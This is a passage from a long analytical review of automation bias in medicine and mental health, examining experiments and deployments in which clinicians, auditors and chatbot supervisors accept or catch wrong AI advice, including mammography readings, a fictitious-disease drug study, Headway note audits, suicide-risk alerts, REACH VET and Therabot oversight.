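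In one of those cases, the researchers accidentally left the diagnosis in the records. They had meant to remove every mention of it, but they missed a sentence stating that a child they called River had autism. The program's result was that River did not have autism. Two of the six participants who saw that result made the right decision, compared with three of the six who read the file without seeing it. These numbers are too small to attribute the difference to the program, but they do show that reviewers may not find or believe a correct answer in a file, even when they have only four files to read.

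*The Clinician in the Loop* describes 33 mental health professionals who considered AI-generated multimodal data, which combine several kinds of information about a patient. They changed their recommendations when the data clearly pointed to a different diagnosis, but mostly did not when the data were nonspecific. This is sensible if the data are right. The study also reports that data the professionals could not easily interpret led to clinical errors. This finding could be compatible with the antidepressant experiment, where a readable list of features accompanied the worst choices, because a clinician may misread a result that comes with no explanation and may also accept a wrong result because its explanation is easy to follow.

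Many therapists now use chatbots, but none of these experiments used a language model to advise a therapist. No published experiment seems to have given therapists deliberately wrong advice from a language model and measured how they responded. Van Zyl warns psychologists about automation bias with language models, but the supporting trial tested physicians.

The closest studies with counsellors looked at other questions. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) reports a randomised study in which more than 90 novice counsellors practised with simulated patients. Some also received feedback from a language model, which included alternatives to their replies. One participant with experience of substance use work called the model's empathetic suggestions "a little scary" for a high-risk patient and rejected them. Another compared a reply with the model's version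 and said, "I questioned myself since the AI's were more well-rounded." The second reaction is riskier if the advice is wrong, since a polished reply can be unsuitable for the patient. However, these are individual remarks from a study that tested whether the feedback improved counsellors' skills.

In *CAIA in Practice* (2026), counsellors used AI assistance for four weeks while answering emails from trained students who played clients. The counsellors found some functions useful, but errors in the generated text quickly undermined their trust. Losing trust could make them review the text more carefully or stop using the good suggestions as well, but neither would happen if nobody noticed the errors.

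## Wrong AI advice in other branches of medicine, and whether trust predicts deference

Few experiments have given mental health clinicians wrong AI advice, and those mostly rely on experts to judge which advice is wrong. Other branches of medicine often have a more definitive way to check, such as a biopsy, and experimenters who invent a disease can set exactly how well its drug works. Two recent experiments outside mental health also asked participants what they thought of AI, so they can test whether people who trust AI more also defer to it more.

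### Radiologists and other doctors

The problem predates the current generation of AI. In 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 papers on automation bias and called it a "fairly robust and generic effect" (quoted in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*). They proposed measuring it by counting negative consultations, in which a clinician has the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches to a wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives the range in that review as 6% to 11%. The measure is strict because it excludes anyone who had not reached an answer before seeing the advice.

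In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), the best-known experiment with modern AI, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
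|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. Experience made a visible difference only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases the software handled well would therefore have had trouble telling the novices from the experts.

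The experiment had no group that read the mammograms without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted. The drop from 82.3% to 45.5% therefore combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of incorrect ones, and the harm alone could be much smaller. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have persuaded the radiologists that the system was reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats results from simulated readings like this one as a reason for further research, not as a measure of what happens in practice.

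In other branches of medicine, the measured effect of wrong AI advice on clinicians ranges from large to none. *Confidence in AI in general practice* cites research on skin cancer in which only 10% of general practitioners correctly disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine readers examine 20 brain scans both with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called the falsely marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI's marks but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

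### Sixty patients with meaningless labels

All of these doctors had to spot an error in a single case, without learning whether they had succeeded. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) made the task easier in one respect by telling physicians the outcome after every decision.

Each physician imagined treating a fictitious rare disease, "Lyndsay syndrome", with a drug still under development. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, and the physicians had no other information about them. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. After the last patient, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

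The labels were unrelated to how patients responded. In Experiment 1, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. Vinas and colleagues define effectiveness as the difference between these rates, so the right rating was 50 for both groups. In Experiment 2, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the right rating was 0.

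| | Patients treated | Average rating of the drug | Right rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Experiment 1, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2, "high sensitivity" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Experiment 2, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels in both experiments. In the first, this would have harmed patients. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with only about 14 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients, even though the drug worked equally well for both groups.

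The rating of 51 in Experiment 1 was close to the right answer of 50, but probably by coincidence, because physicians in Experiment 2 gave nearly the same rating to a drug that did nothing. The pairs of ratings from the two experiments are so similar that they seem to depend much more on the labels than on the drug. The ratings for the "high sensitivity" groups are also close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have judged the drug by how often treated patients got better, without allowing for those who would have got better anyway.

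They had the information to do this, at least in Experiment 2. The average physician gave the drug to about 11 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients, of whom about 8 would have recovered, and withheld it from 19, of whom about 13 would have recovered. The recovery rates are the same, but working them out without a written record is hard for anyone, because it requires keeping four running totals for each label across 60 patients.

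Following the labels also made the error harder to discover. In Experiment 1, the average physician left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. Physicians who treated more of the "low sensitivity" patients tended to rate the drug higher for that group (correlations of 0.40 in Experiment 1 and 0.57 in Experiment 2). Treating more patients may have given them more recoveries to remember, or they may have used the drug more because they thought it was working.

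Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that some of this deference may have been sensible. The physicians had never heard of the disease, and doctors learn to work within established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, so they may have assumed it had. This is a good defence of how they treated the first few patients, but a weaker one of their final ratings, for which they could draw on 60 outcomes.

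The participants came from Prolific, an online platform that pays research participants, and they reported their own profession. Anyone who clicked at random would have treated the two groups alike, so random clicking can't have caused the difference. But participants who wanted to finish quickly might have just followed the labels, and their answers would have looked the same as those of physicians who trusted the AI.

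### Whether the believers deferred more

Vinas and colleagues expected physicians who thought well of AI to follow the labels more closely. In Experiment 1, they tested this by asking physicians, after the last patient, to rate the reliability of the AI's classification from 1 to 5 and complete a 20-item questionnaire about their attitudes to AI in general.

The physicians rated the classification's reliability at 3.65 on average, above the midpoint, even though they had just seen 60 outcomes that contradicted it. If believing the classification led physicians to defer to it, those who rated it more reliable should have treated the two groups more differently, but the link between perceived reliability and the gap in treatment was close to zero (p = 0.843; chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about 84% of the time).

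Attitudes to AI in general came closer to a significant link with the treatment gap, but neither positive attitudes (p = 0.073) nor negative attitudes (p = 0.146) met the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper does not give the direction of the link with positive attitudes.

Experiment 1 was too small to rule out a modest effect. A study of 105 people has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.27, but the result for positive attitudes corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18. A real correlation of that size would reach significance less than half the time in a study this size. Sample size is a less convincing explanation for the reliability result, because the observed link was close to zero. Vinas and colleagues dropped both measures from Experiment 2, so their second group of physicians can't help answer the question.

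The timing of the questions would matter more if the study had found a link. A physician who followed the labels and saw many "high sensitivity" patients recover might conclude that the AI was reliable, so deference would have caused the belief. But that would also have produced a correlation, and the study found none. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people may hold automatic attitudes to technology that differ from those they report. This is possible, but the researchers did not measure such attitudes.

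Neither measure captures perceived objectivity. "Reliable" is closer to "accurate", and the general questionnaire covers hopes and fears about AI of many kinds.

The experiment also had no group that received the same labels from a human source, so it can't show that the machine had any special authority. An earlier version suggests that it had none. In that version, Vinas and colleagues gave the task to members of the public without describing the classification as the work of an AI, and those participants followed the labels too. People may find it hard to ignore a category once somebody has put a patient in it. This would be consistent with the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which labelling advice as AI-generated made no significant difference to doctors' diagnoses.

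### Annotators who liked AI

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report* cites. Participants in the United States, recruited through Prolific, judged whether figures for greenhouse gas emissions were correct. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure that supposedly came from an AI, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and the suggestion was wrong on four of those.

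A week earlier, some of the participants had completed a six-item questionnaire about AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more of the wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. The pattern remained after Beck and colleagues controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Attitudes predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic did.

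The link is less certain than the total of 2,784 participants suggests, because only 1,230 of them had answered the questionnaire. Beck and colleagues randomly assigned some features of the task, but not attitudes, so sceptics may have done better for another reason, such as being more careful in general. No group checked the tables without AI suggestions. Such a group might have shown whether the sceptics were simply better at reading tables.

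The sceptics also rejected more suggestions that were right. They were still more accurate overall, but this may be because most of the scored suggestions were wrong. The following invented figures show how their advantage could change with a more accurate tool.

| | Enthusiast | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 40% | 20% |
| Right suggestions rejected | 20% | 30% |
| Mistakes in 70 decisions, when 40 suggestions are wrong | 22 | 17 |
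| Mistakes in 100 decisions, when 10 suggestions are wrong | 22 | 29 |

In the first pair of totals, where the proportion of wrong suggestions is the same as in the experiment, the sceptic makes fewer mistakes. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, the sceptic still accepts fewer of its errors (2 against 4) but makes more mistakes in total. Whether a service should prefer the sceptic depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong "low risk" than to reject a correct one.

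The study assigned participants to different conditions at random. Half had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and they made fewer corrections as a result. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for those who only had to click). The extra effort seems to have discouraged both right and wrong corrections. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference, nor did it matter whether the AI's first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. This last finding is some reason to doubt that ten correct suggestions explain the mammogram result, though three tables may be too few for participants to form an opinion of the AI.

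Participants were much more likely to catch errors that were easy to see. They caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions.

### How both results could be right

Both experiments are consistent with a weak link between attitudes and deference. A study of 1,230 people has a good chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.08, which is less than a third of the smallest correlation that Vinas and colleagues could reliably detect. Attitudes could therefore have a small effect among physicians too, but one too weak to help much in predicting what any one physician will do.

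The tasks also differed in whether people could check the AI's answer, and scepticism may help only when they can. An annotator who doubts the AI can look at the table again and find the right figure, but a physician who doubted the AI's label had no other information about the patient.

Some other evidence suggests a link between trust and deference, including the 2026 review in which clinicians who trusted AI more accepted more of its recommendations. But clinicians who trust a good tool should accept more of its advice, so this does not show that they accept more wrong advice. Goddard and colleagues listed trust in the system as a possible cause of automation bias, along with inexperience, overconfidence, heavy workload and interface design. Rosbach and colleagues, however, describe later research on these causes as inconclusive.

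Trust in AI may affect clinicians' confidence more than their decisions. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, asked radiology residents why they had changed their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, they gave a mix of reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

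Clinicians can also miss a machine's errors without trusting it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that people become complacent about automated systems when other tasks compete for their attention. A nurse with 30 referrals and a ringing telephone may skip a check she considers essential. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an eye-tracking study of radiologists. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the radiologists spent less time looking at it, and the proportion of cancers they found fell from 71% to 39%.

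*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes earlier experiments in which people opened the information that proved the software wrong but followed the software anyway, which the paper calls "looking-but-not-seeing". If inattention is the main cause, asking clinicians what they believe about AI would reveal little about how well they will check its advice.

### Smaller effects among experts

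Some studies find much less deference than the mammography experiment did. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown on half of the images.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level of tumour cells that one kind of genetic test requires. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI, or about 7%, someone who had been right without the AI changed to a wrong answer that matched the AI's. In another 29, someone who had been wrong changed to a right answer.

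The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Suppose the AI was wrong about 5 of the 20 images, which would make 140 assessments, and the experts had answered 100 of those correctly without AI. The 38 harmful changes would then be 38% of the right answers that wrong advice could have changed. The paper does not give the real figure, but it must be higher than 7%. Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because a pathologist who estimates 24% one day could well estimate 26% two weeks later. No group repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens.

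The AI still made the experts more accurate on average, reducing their error from about 14 percentage points to about 12. They moved about 74% of the way towards its estimates when these were closer to the truth than their own, and still moved about 30% of the way when these were further away. This suggests that they could partly tell good advice from bad, although a careful second look at the image would also have brought their answers closer to the truth.

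The countdown did not increase the number of harmful changes, which was 19 both with and without it. But the resulting wrong answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19 without it. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, and those who had been more confident when working alone probably did too. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence could be a sign of independence or deference, depending on when they are asked about it.

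Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suggest that experiments may exaggerate automation bias by using unsuitable participants and tasks. Of the studies they reviewed, nine found automation bias and four did not. Several of the nine paid members of the public to do tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies that gave experts a realistic task from their own work found much weaker evidence of the bias, and these included all four that found none.

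This criticism is fair for the annotation experiment and partly fair for the experiment with 60 patients, in which real physicians treated a fictional disease. It applies less to the mammography experiment, in which radiologists did a version of their ordinary work and even the very experienced ones were wrong more often than right when the AI was wrong. Ziadeh and Knoche also counted studies by their conclusions without comparing effect sizes, and a small study of experts can easily miss a real effect.

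Medical expertise seems to offer some protection against wrong AI advice, but expertise in AI may offer less. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians who had been through AI training.

### What carries over to mental health

The percentages from these experiments do not apply to mental health care. A mental health clinician usually knows far more about a patient, as Owen did about Denise, than the physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* knew about theirs, and can use that knowledge to question a wrong label.

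In other respects, errors look harder to catch in mental health care. Ziadeh and Knoche found that most studies showing automation bias involved predictions about the future, where the data omit things that matter, such as how much support a patient has from family. A 90-day suicide risk score is one such prediction. Ziadeh and Knoche also report that people rely on AI most in cases of moderate severity with conflicting signs, which would describe a large share of referrals to a community team.

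The errors may also be of a kind that people rarely notice. A wrong date or dose in an AI-drafted therapy note resembles the mistyped figures that annotators usually caught. Describing a patient's grief as depression is more like the errors they mostly missed, because every fact in the note may be accurate and the reader has to understand the patient to see what is wrong.

Experience may give mental health clinicians less protection against wrong AI advice than it gives radiologists. Radiologists can often find out from a biopsy or a later scan whether they were right, and so learn which of their impressions to trust. A psychiatrist with 20 years in practice may have received little feedback that good. The psychiatrist may be as confident as the radiologist and as willing to overrule the software, with less justification for either.

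A service would learn more about which staff are good at reviewing AI advice by inserting a few cases with known errors and seeing who catches them than by asking staff what they think of AI. Many clinicians say in surveys that AI could be biased, and the annotation experiment gives some reason to expect that these clinicians will let fewer errors through. But the experiment with physicians found no clear link, and the sceptical annotators also rejected more good suggestions.

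The most worrying possibility for mental health care is that therapists' own results could seem to confirm a wrong label. Suppose a clinic's software labels 50 patients as likely to benefit from trauma therapy and 50 as unlikely, but the labels are worthless because half of all patients who have the therapy improve, whatever their label. Following the labels, the therapists treat 40 of the "likely" group, of whom 20 improve, and 10 of the "unlikely" group, of whom 5 improve. The rate among treated patients is 50% in both groups, but a therapist looking back over the year will remember many more successes among the patients the software recommended, and will not think of the 40 untreated patients in the "unlikely" group as failures of the software.

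## What happens when clinicians review AI output in working services

Studies of working services can show how clinicians with real patients and workloads change their decisions once AI output appears on their screens. They can seldom show whether the decisions got better, because these services have no planted errors to count.

### Ten auditors at Headway

Headway, a US network of 80,000 mental health providers, employs licensed therapists to audit the notes providers write after a patient's first assessment. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient Mental Health* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten of these auditors before and after Headway began showing them a language model's verdicts.

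For each note, the auditor passes or fails 13 items, such as whether the provider took a trauma history, asked about suicidal thoughts and planned an evidence-based treatment. Providers who fall short receive training and another evaluation, so wrongly failing an item takes up a colleague's time. If the auditor wrongly passes an item, a provider who forgets to ask about self-harm may go uncorrected. All the auditors had practised for at least three years and had matched expert answers on at least 90% of items in training.

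Between April and July 2025, the auditors reviewed 9,711 notes without AI. In August and September, they reviewed 2,677 notes with verdicts from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The model looked for relevant passages in the note, chose "pass" or "fail" for each item and gave a short reason that cited the text. Auditors saw all of this before recording their own decision.

The average pass rate rose by only about 2 percentage points, but individual changes ranged from a fall of 35 points to a rise of 35. McLeod and colleagues call these auditor-level changes, although each one seems to describe one auditor on one item, which would make 130 changes. Their margin of error for the average, about 1.4 points either way, fits 130 changes much better than ten, one per auditor. So probably no auditor became 35 points stricter or more lenient overall, and they report that none of the ten auditors stood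 out.

Chance could explain some of this spread, but probably not swings of 35 points. If the auditors split the work evenly, each judged every item about 970 times before the change and 270 times after it. With that many judgments, chance would rarely move a pass rate by more than about 7 points. But an auditor who reviewed only a few notes in one period could show a larger swing by chance.

The large changes in pass rates were on items where auditors agreed with the model more than 90% of the time, and rates hardly changed where agreement was lower. Auditors passed fewer treatment plans than before, and agreed with the model about nearly all of them. They passed more notes on history of trauma, self-harm and harming others, again with high agreement.

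Deference would produce this pattern. An auditor who adopts the model's verdicts on trauma history will agree with nearly all of them, and the auditor's pass rate will move to match the model's. It will rise if the auditor had been stricter than the model and fall if the auditor had been more lenient, which could explain why the changes went in both directions. But an auditor who was rightly convinced by the model's evidence would produce the same pattern. McLeod and colleagues point out that auditors can easily miss trauma because it may come up in several parts of a note.

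### Better audits or more deference

Nobody established the right verdicts for a sample of notes independently of both the auditors and the model, so we can't tell which had happened. Agreement between the auditors and the model is a poor substitute for that check. Suppose that auditors working alone judge 90 of 100 items correctly, that the model judges 80 correctly, and that their mistakes are unrelated.

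| | Auditors alone | Auditors adopt half of the verdicts they disagree with | Auditors adopt only the verdicts that correct their mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items on which auditors and model agree | 74 | 87 | 82 |
| Items the auditors judge correctly | 90 | 85 | 98 |

Agreement rises in both of the last two columns, although the audits get worse in one and better in the other. Agreement also gives a misleading picture of the model, because Headway judges the model mainly by the auditors' ratings. In the middle column, the model would seem to have improved from 74% to 87%, even though it is still right 80% of the time.

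Headway also didn't randomize which notes auditors reviewed with the model's verdicts visible, so something else that changed over the summer could have shifted the pass rates. For instance, providers who failed an audit received training and may have started writing fuller trauma histories. Auditors would then have passed more notes, and agreed with the model more often, without deferring to it. Running the model on the 9,711 earlier notes would have shown how often auditors agreed with it before they could see its verdicts.

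Average review time fell by about 43 seconds per note, from 8.77 minutes to 8.06. Auditors who spend eight minutes on a note are probably still reading it. But times varied widely from note to note, so some notes could have been approved very quickly.

Headway studied its own auditors and its own tool, and it has an interest in faster audits. McLeod and colleagues still treat deference as a serious possibility, but they did not measure how much the auditors trusted the model. It is therefore unclear whether auditors who thought the model more objective than themselves changed their judgments more.

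### Suicide-risk alerts in neurology clinics

Headway's auditors had to record a decision on every item, but a clinician who receives a suicide-risk alert can often continue the appointment without responding to it. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the form of the alert matters. The six-month trial took place at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, in neurology clinics that did not routinely screen every patient for suicide risk.

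A statistical model estimated each patient's chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days, using diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographics. It put the risk at 2% or more in 596 of 7,732 appointments. The researchers randomly assigned these appointments to one of two alerts. In one group, a window popped up on the clinician's screen. In the other, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in the patient summary panel, and the clinician had to hover over them to open the same window.

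| | Pop-up | Passive notice |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

Both groups received the same prediction from the same model, so clinicians' views of its objectivity or accuracy don't explain the tenfold difference in decisions to assess. Many may not have seen the passive notice. Even with the pop-up, clinicians decided to assess in fewer than half of the appointments, and when they did, they documented an assessment only about half the time. Some may have asked the questions without writing down the answers, and others may have clicked the button just to close the window.

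Clinicians who ignored the alerts may have had good reason. The model's estimates implied about 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients within 30 days, but the researchers found no attempts or episodes of suicidal thoughts in the records of either group. Those records could have missed events treated elsewhere, or the model may have overestimated the risk for neurology patients. Clinicians called the alert inappropriate for the patient in four of the 40 comments they left.

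In the same clinics a year earlier, clinicians had documented an assessment in 8% of appointments with patients at similar predicted risk, twice the rate in the passive group. Clinicians getting used to pop-ups may have started to treat the absence of one as reassurance, which would be an omission error. The trial can't test that explanation, and the comparison across years is weak. Only five of the 71 clinicians were psychologists, so the results may differ in a mental health team.

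### Veterans flagged by REACH VET

The US Veterans Health Administration runs a much larger programme called REACH VET. Every month, a model identifies the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest predicted risk of suicide. *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), describes what happens next. A coordinator finds a clinician for each newly flagged veteran. The clinician must review the veteran's records for gaps in care, contact the veteran to discuss the risk and offer more help, and document this work. Managers can track these steps on a dashboard.

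At first, clinicians left many flags unanswered. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, tracked how clinicians responded from March 2017 to December 2018.

| Share of flagged veterans | March 2017 | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician acknowledged the flag | 50.5% | 90.7% |
| Clinician re-evaluated the veteran's care | 46.1% | 87.5% |
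| Someone tried to contact the veteran | 43.2% | 85.5% |
| Someone reached the veteran | 32% | 61% |

Officials told GAO that by June 2022 clinicians were re-evaluating care for 99% of the veterans flagged by the REACH VET model. Clinicians had a required task, a deadline and a dashboard that showed whether they had done it, while the model had not become much more persuasive over the previous five years. *Impact of Implementation Facilitation on the REACH VET Clinical Program for Veterans* followed 23 facilities that had been missing their completion targets. The facilities improved over time on every measure, but extra support from outside facilitators had a significant effect only on attempts to contact veterans.

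A completion rate of 99% shows that clinicians did the paperwork, but not how carefully they reviewed each case. Officials at all seven facilities GAO visited said they already knew most of the flagged veterans because those veterans were in care. Between February 2017 and June 2021, 72% of the model's flags were for someone it had flagged before, and it flagged over 1,400 veterans more than 20 times each. Clinicians don't have to repeat the outreach for these veterans. A clinician who sees the same name for the fifteenth time may reasonably just glance at the file, but could then miss that something has changed.

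The flags did provide some new information. About 76% of the veterans identified in those years had no earlier warning in their records that they were at high risk of suicide. A clinician can know a veteran well and still not have considered that the veteran might be at risk. One official told GAO that the model had identified newly diagnosed cancer patients who were often in hospital but had no contact with mental health services.

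McCarthy and colleagues compared flagged veterans with veterans just below the threshold, and with similar groups from before the programme began. Participation was associated with fewer documented suicide attempts, fewer psychiatric admissions and more new safety plans, but not with fewer deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, extended the follow-up to two years and again found no association with suicide or other deaths. They estimate that detecting a 10% difference in suicide risk over a year would require about 1.4 million patients, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

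Suicide is rare even among flagged veterans. In McCarthy and colleagues' data, 0.28% of them died by suicide within six months. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* (2025) reports that 0.05% of the model's positive predictions proved correct and that it missed 98.1% of suicide deaths.

REACH VET and the Vanderbilt alert both leave the judgment to clinicians, so following them usually means assessing a patient more carefully, not adopting the machine's answer. Deference would be more dangerous if clinicians came to assume that patients without a flag were safe. The Veterans Health Administration guards against this by screening patients for suicide risk at least once a year, whether or not the model has flagged them. The completion rates on the REACH VET dashboard cover only flagged veterans, so they could reach 100% while clinicians paid less attention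 to everyone else.

### Who reads a therapy chatbot's messages

A chatbot that talks to patients is harder to supervise than a monthly list of names because it produces far more text. Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, probably received the closest supervision in a published trial. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025) reports that staff stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

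Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, describe a trial in which clinicians supervised all of Therabot's replies. The trial had 210 participants, and those who used the chatbot sent an average of 260 messages each over four weeks. If about half of the participants had access to it, they sent roughly 26,000 messages in total. Assuming about one reply per message, staff corrected around one reply in 2,000.

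That rate could mean that Therabot seldom made mistakes or that its supervisors seldom caught them. A supervisor who reads thousands of acceptable replies in a row is in much the same position as the users in the 2019 safety review, who caught the fewest errors when the system was generally reliable. A second team could have estimated how many bad replies got through by reading a sample of the conversations without knowing what the first team had flagged.

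The supervisors seem to have read the replies after participants received them, since they corrected the bad ones instead of blocking them. How soon they review replies therefore matters, especially at night. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that participants used Therabot more at times associated with feeling unwell, such as the middle of the night. A clinician who starts work at nine can correct bad advice given at three in the morning, but the participant may already have acted on it.

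Counsellors supervised another chatbot, VCounselor, in real time during its sessions. Other teams used software to choose which messages people should read. The developers of Clare had a separate model deliberately flag too many messages so that human moderators could decide which ones mattered. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (2026) gives a response time for this kind of review. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (2026) describes therapists who could monitor a chatbot used alongside group therapy for students. Woebot Health relied mainly on automated safeguards when Campellone, Flom and colleagues tested a generative version of its chatbot in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*.

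| Chatbot | Arrangement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Clinicians supervised every reply | 15 interventions for safety, 13 to correct the chatbot |
| Wellness chatbot for depression and anxiety | Reviewers checked automated safety alerts | Alerts for 8% of participants, all checked within two hours, none needing outreach |
| Student group therapy chatbot | Therapists could monitor exchanges and receive alerts | No alerts |
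| Woebot, generative version | Automated filters, with monitoring for adverse events | Four instances of undesired behaviour, no serious harm |

These counts don't show which chatbots are safer, because each team looked for different things. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that none of the 21 studies in their review explicitly defined an adverse event. Several trials also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, so their supervisors had fewer emergencies to find.

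An absence of alerts is also hard to interpret. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations contain a sign of danger, and the software flags 80 conversations, including 16 of those 20. Even a reviewer who judges all 80 perfectly will miss four people in danger, because nobody reads their conversations. If the service checks the reviewer's work using only flagged conversations, the reviewer will get a perfect score despite those four misses.

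Olisaeloka and colleagues report that a chatbot called HopeBot responded to simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance and did not direct the user to emergency care. They also found that most of the studies they examined reported no human monitoring while people were using the chatbot. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (2025), a meta-analysis, counts 18 studies with "some form of human support" and eight without any. But support here includes a teacher supervising a class, which is very different from a clinician reading the replies.

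Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that reading every message, as in the Therabot trial, could work on a large scale. According to DHInsights, a digital health site, most commercial products lack this kind of oversight. Because the Therabot results come from a chatbot supervised by a team of clinicians, a company offering a similar chatbot without that team could not assume it would be as safe.

### Doctors whose notes did not change

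A trial at two general hospitals in western China found no sign that doctors were adopting an AI's conclusions. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and then writes a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Two-thirds of the patients used PreA, alone or with help from staff. For the rest, the specialist received only the patient's age and sex.

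Doctors spent an average of 15 seconds on each PreA report. Their consultations with patients who had used PreA alone lasted 3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 minutes in the control group. Of the 111 doctors, 72 found PreA useful for their decisions, and most of those 72 valued its suggested diagnoses.

Tao and colleagues tested whether doctors were simply adopting PreA's conclusions by training a program to distinguish the notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who had not. The program did no better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences between the groups in recorded histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatments. This is stronger evidence than Headway's because the trial had a proper comparison group, with patients assigned at random.

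However, doctors in the trial read the report on the patient's phone, to prevent them from pasting it into their notes. A doctor could still have accepted PreA's diagnosis and written it up in the usual way. The program learned from fewer than 600 notes, so it may have missed subtle differences. The comparison of diagnoses counted only how many each doctor recorded, not which ones.

When the researchers compared PreA's reports with the doctors' notes, the two agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and openly disagreed in fewer than 6%. In the rest, more than a quarter of the total, the doctor had not recorded a diagnosis. When the doctor did record one, it matched PreA's more than 90% of the time. Headway's auditors showed their largest changes at about this level of agreement, but the PreA doctors might well have reached the same diagnoses on their own.

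The shorter consultations suggest that doctors did rely on the reports to some extent, perhaps by skipping questions that PreA had already asked. Alternatively, patients may have explained themselves better after practising on the chatbot. If PreA had missed something important in a patient's history, a doctor who skipped questions on that topic would have missed it too, and the note would have looked normal.

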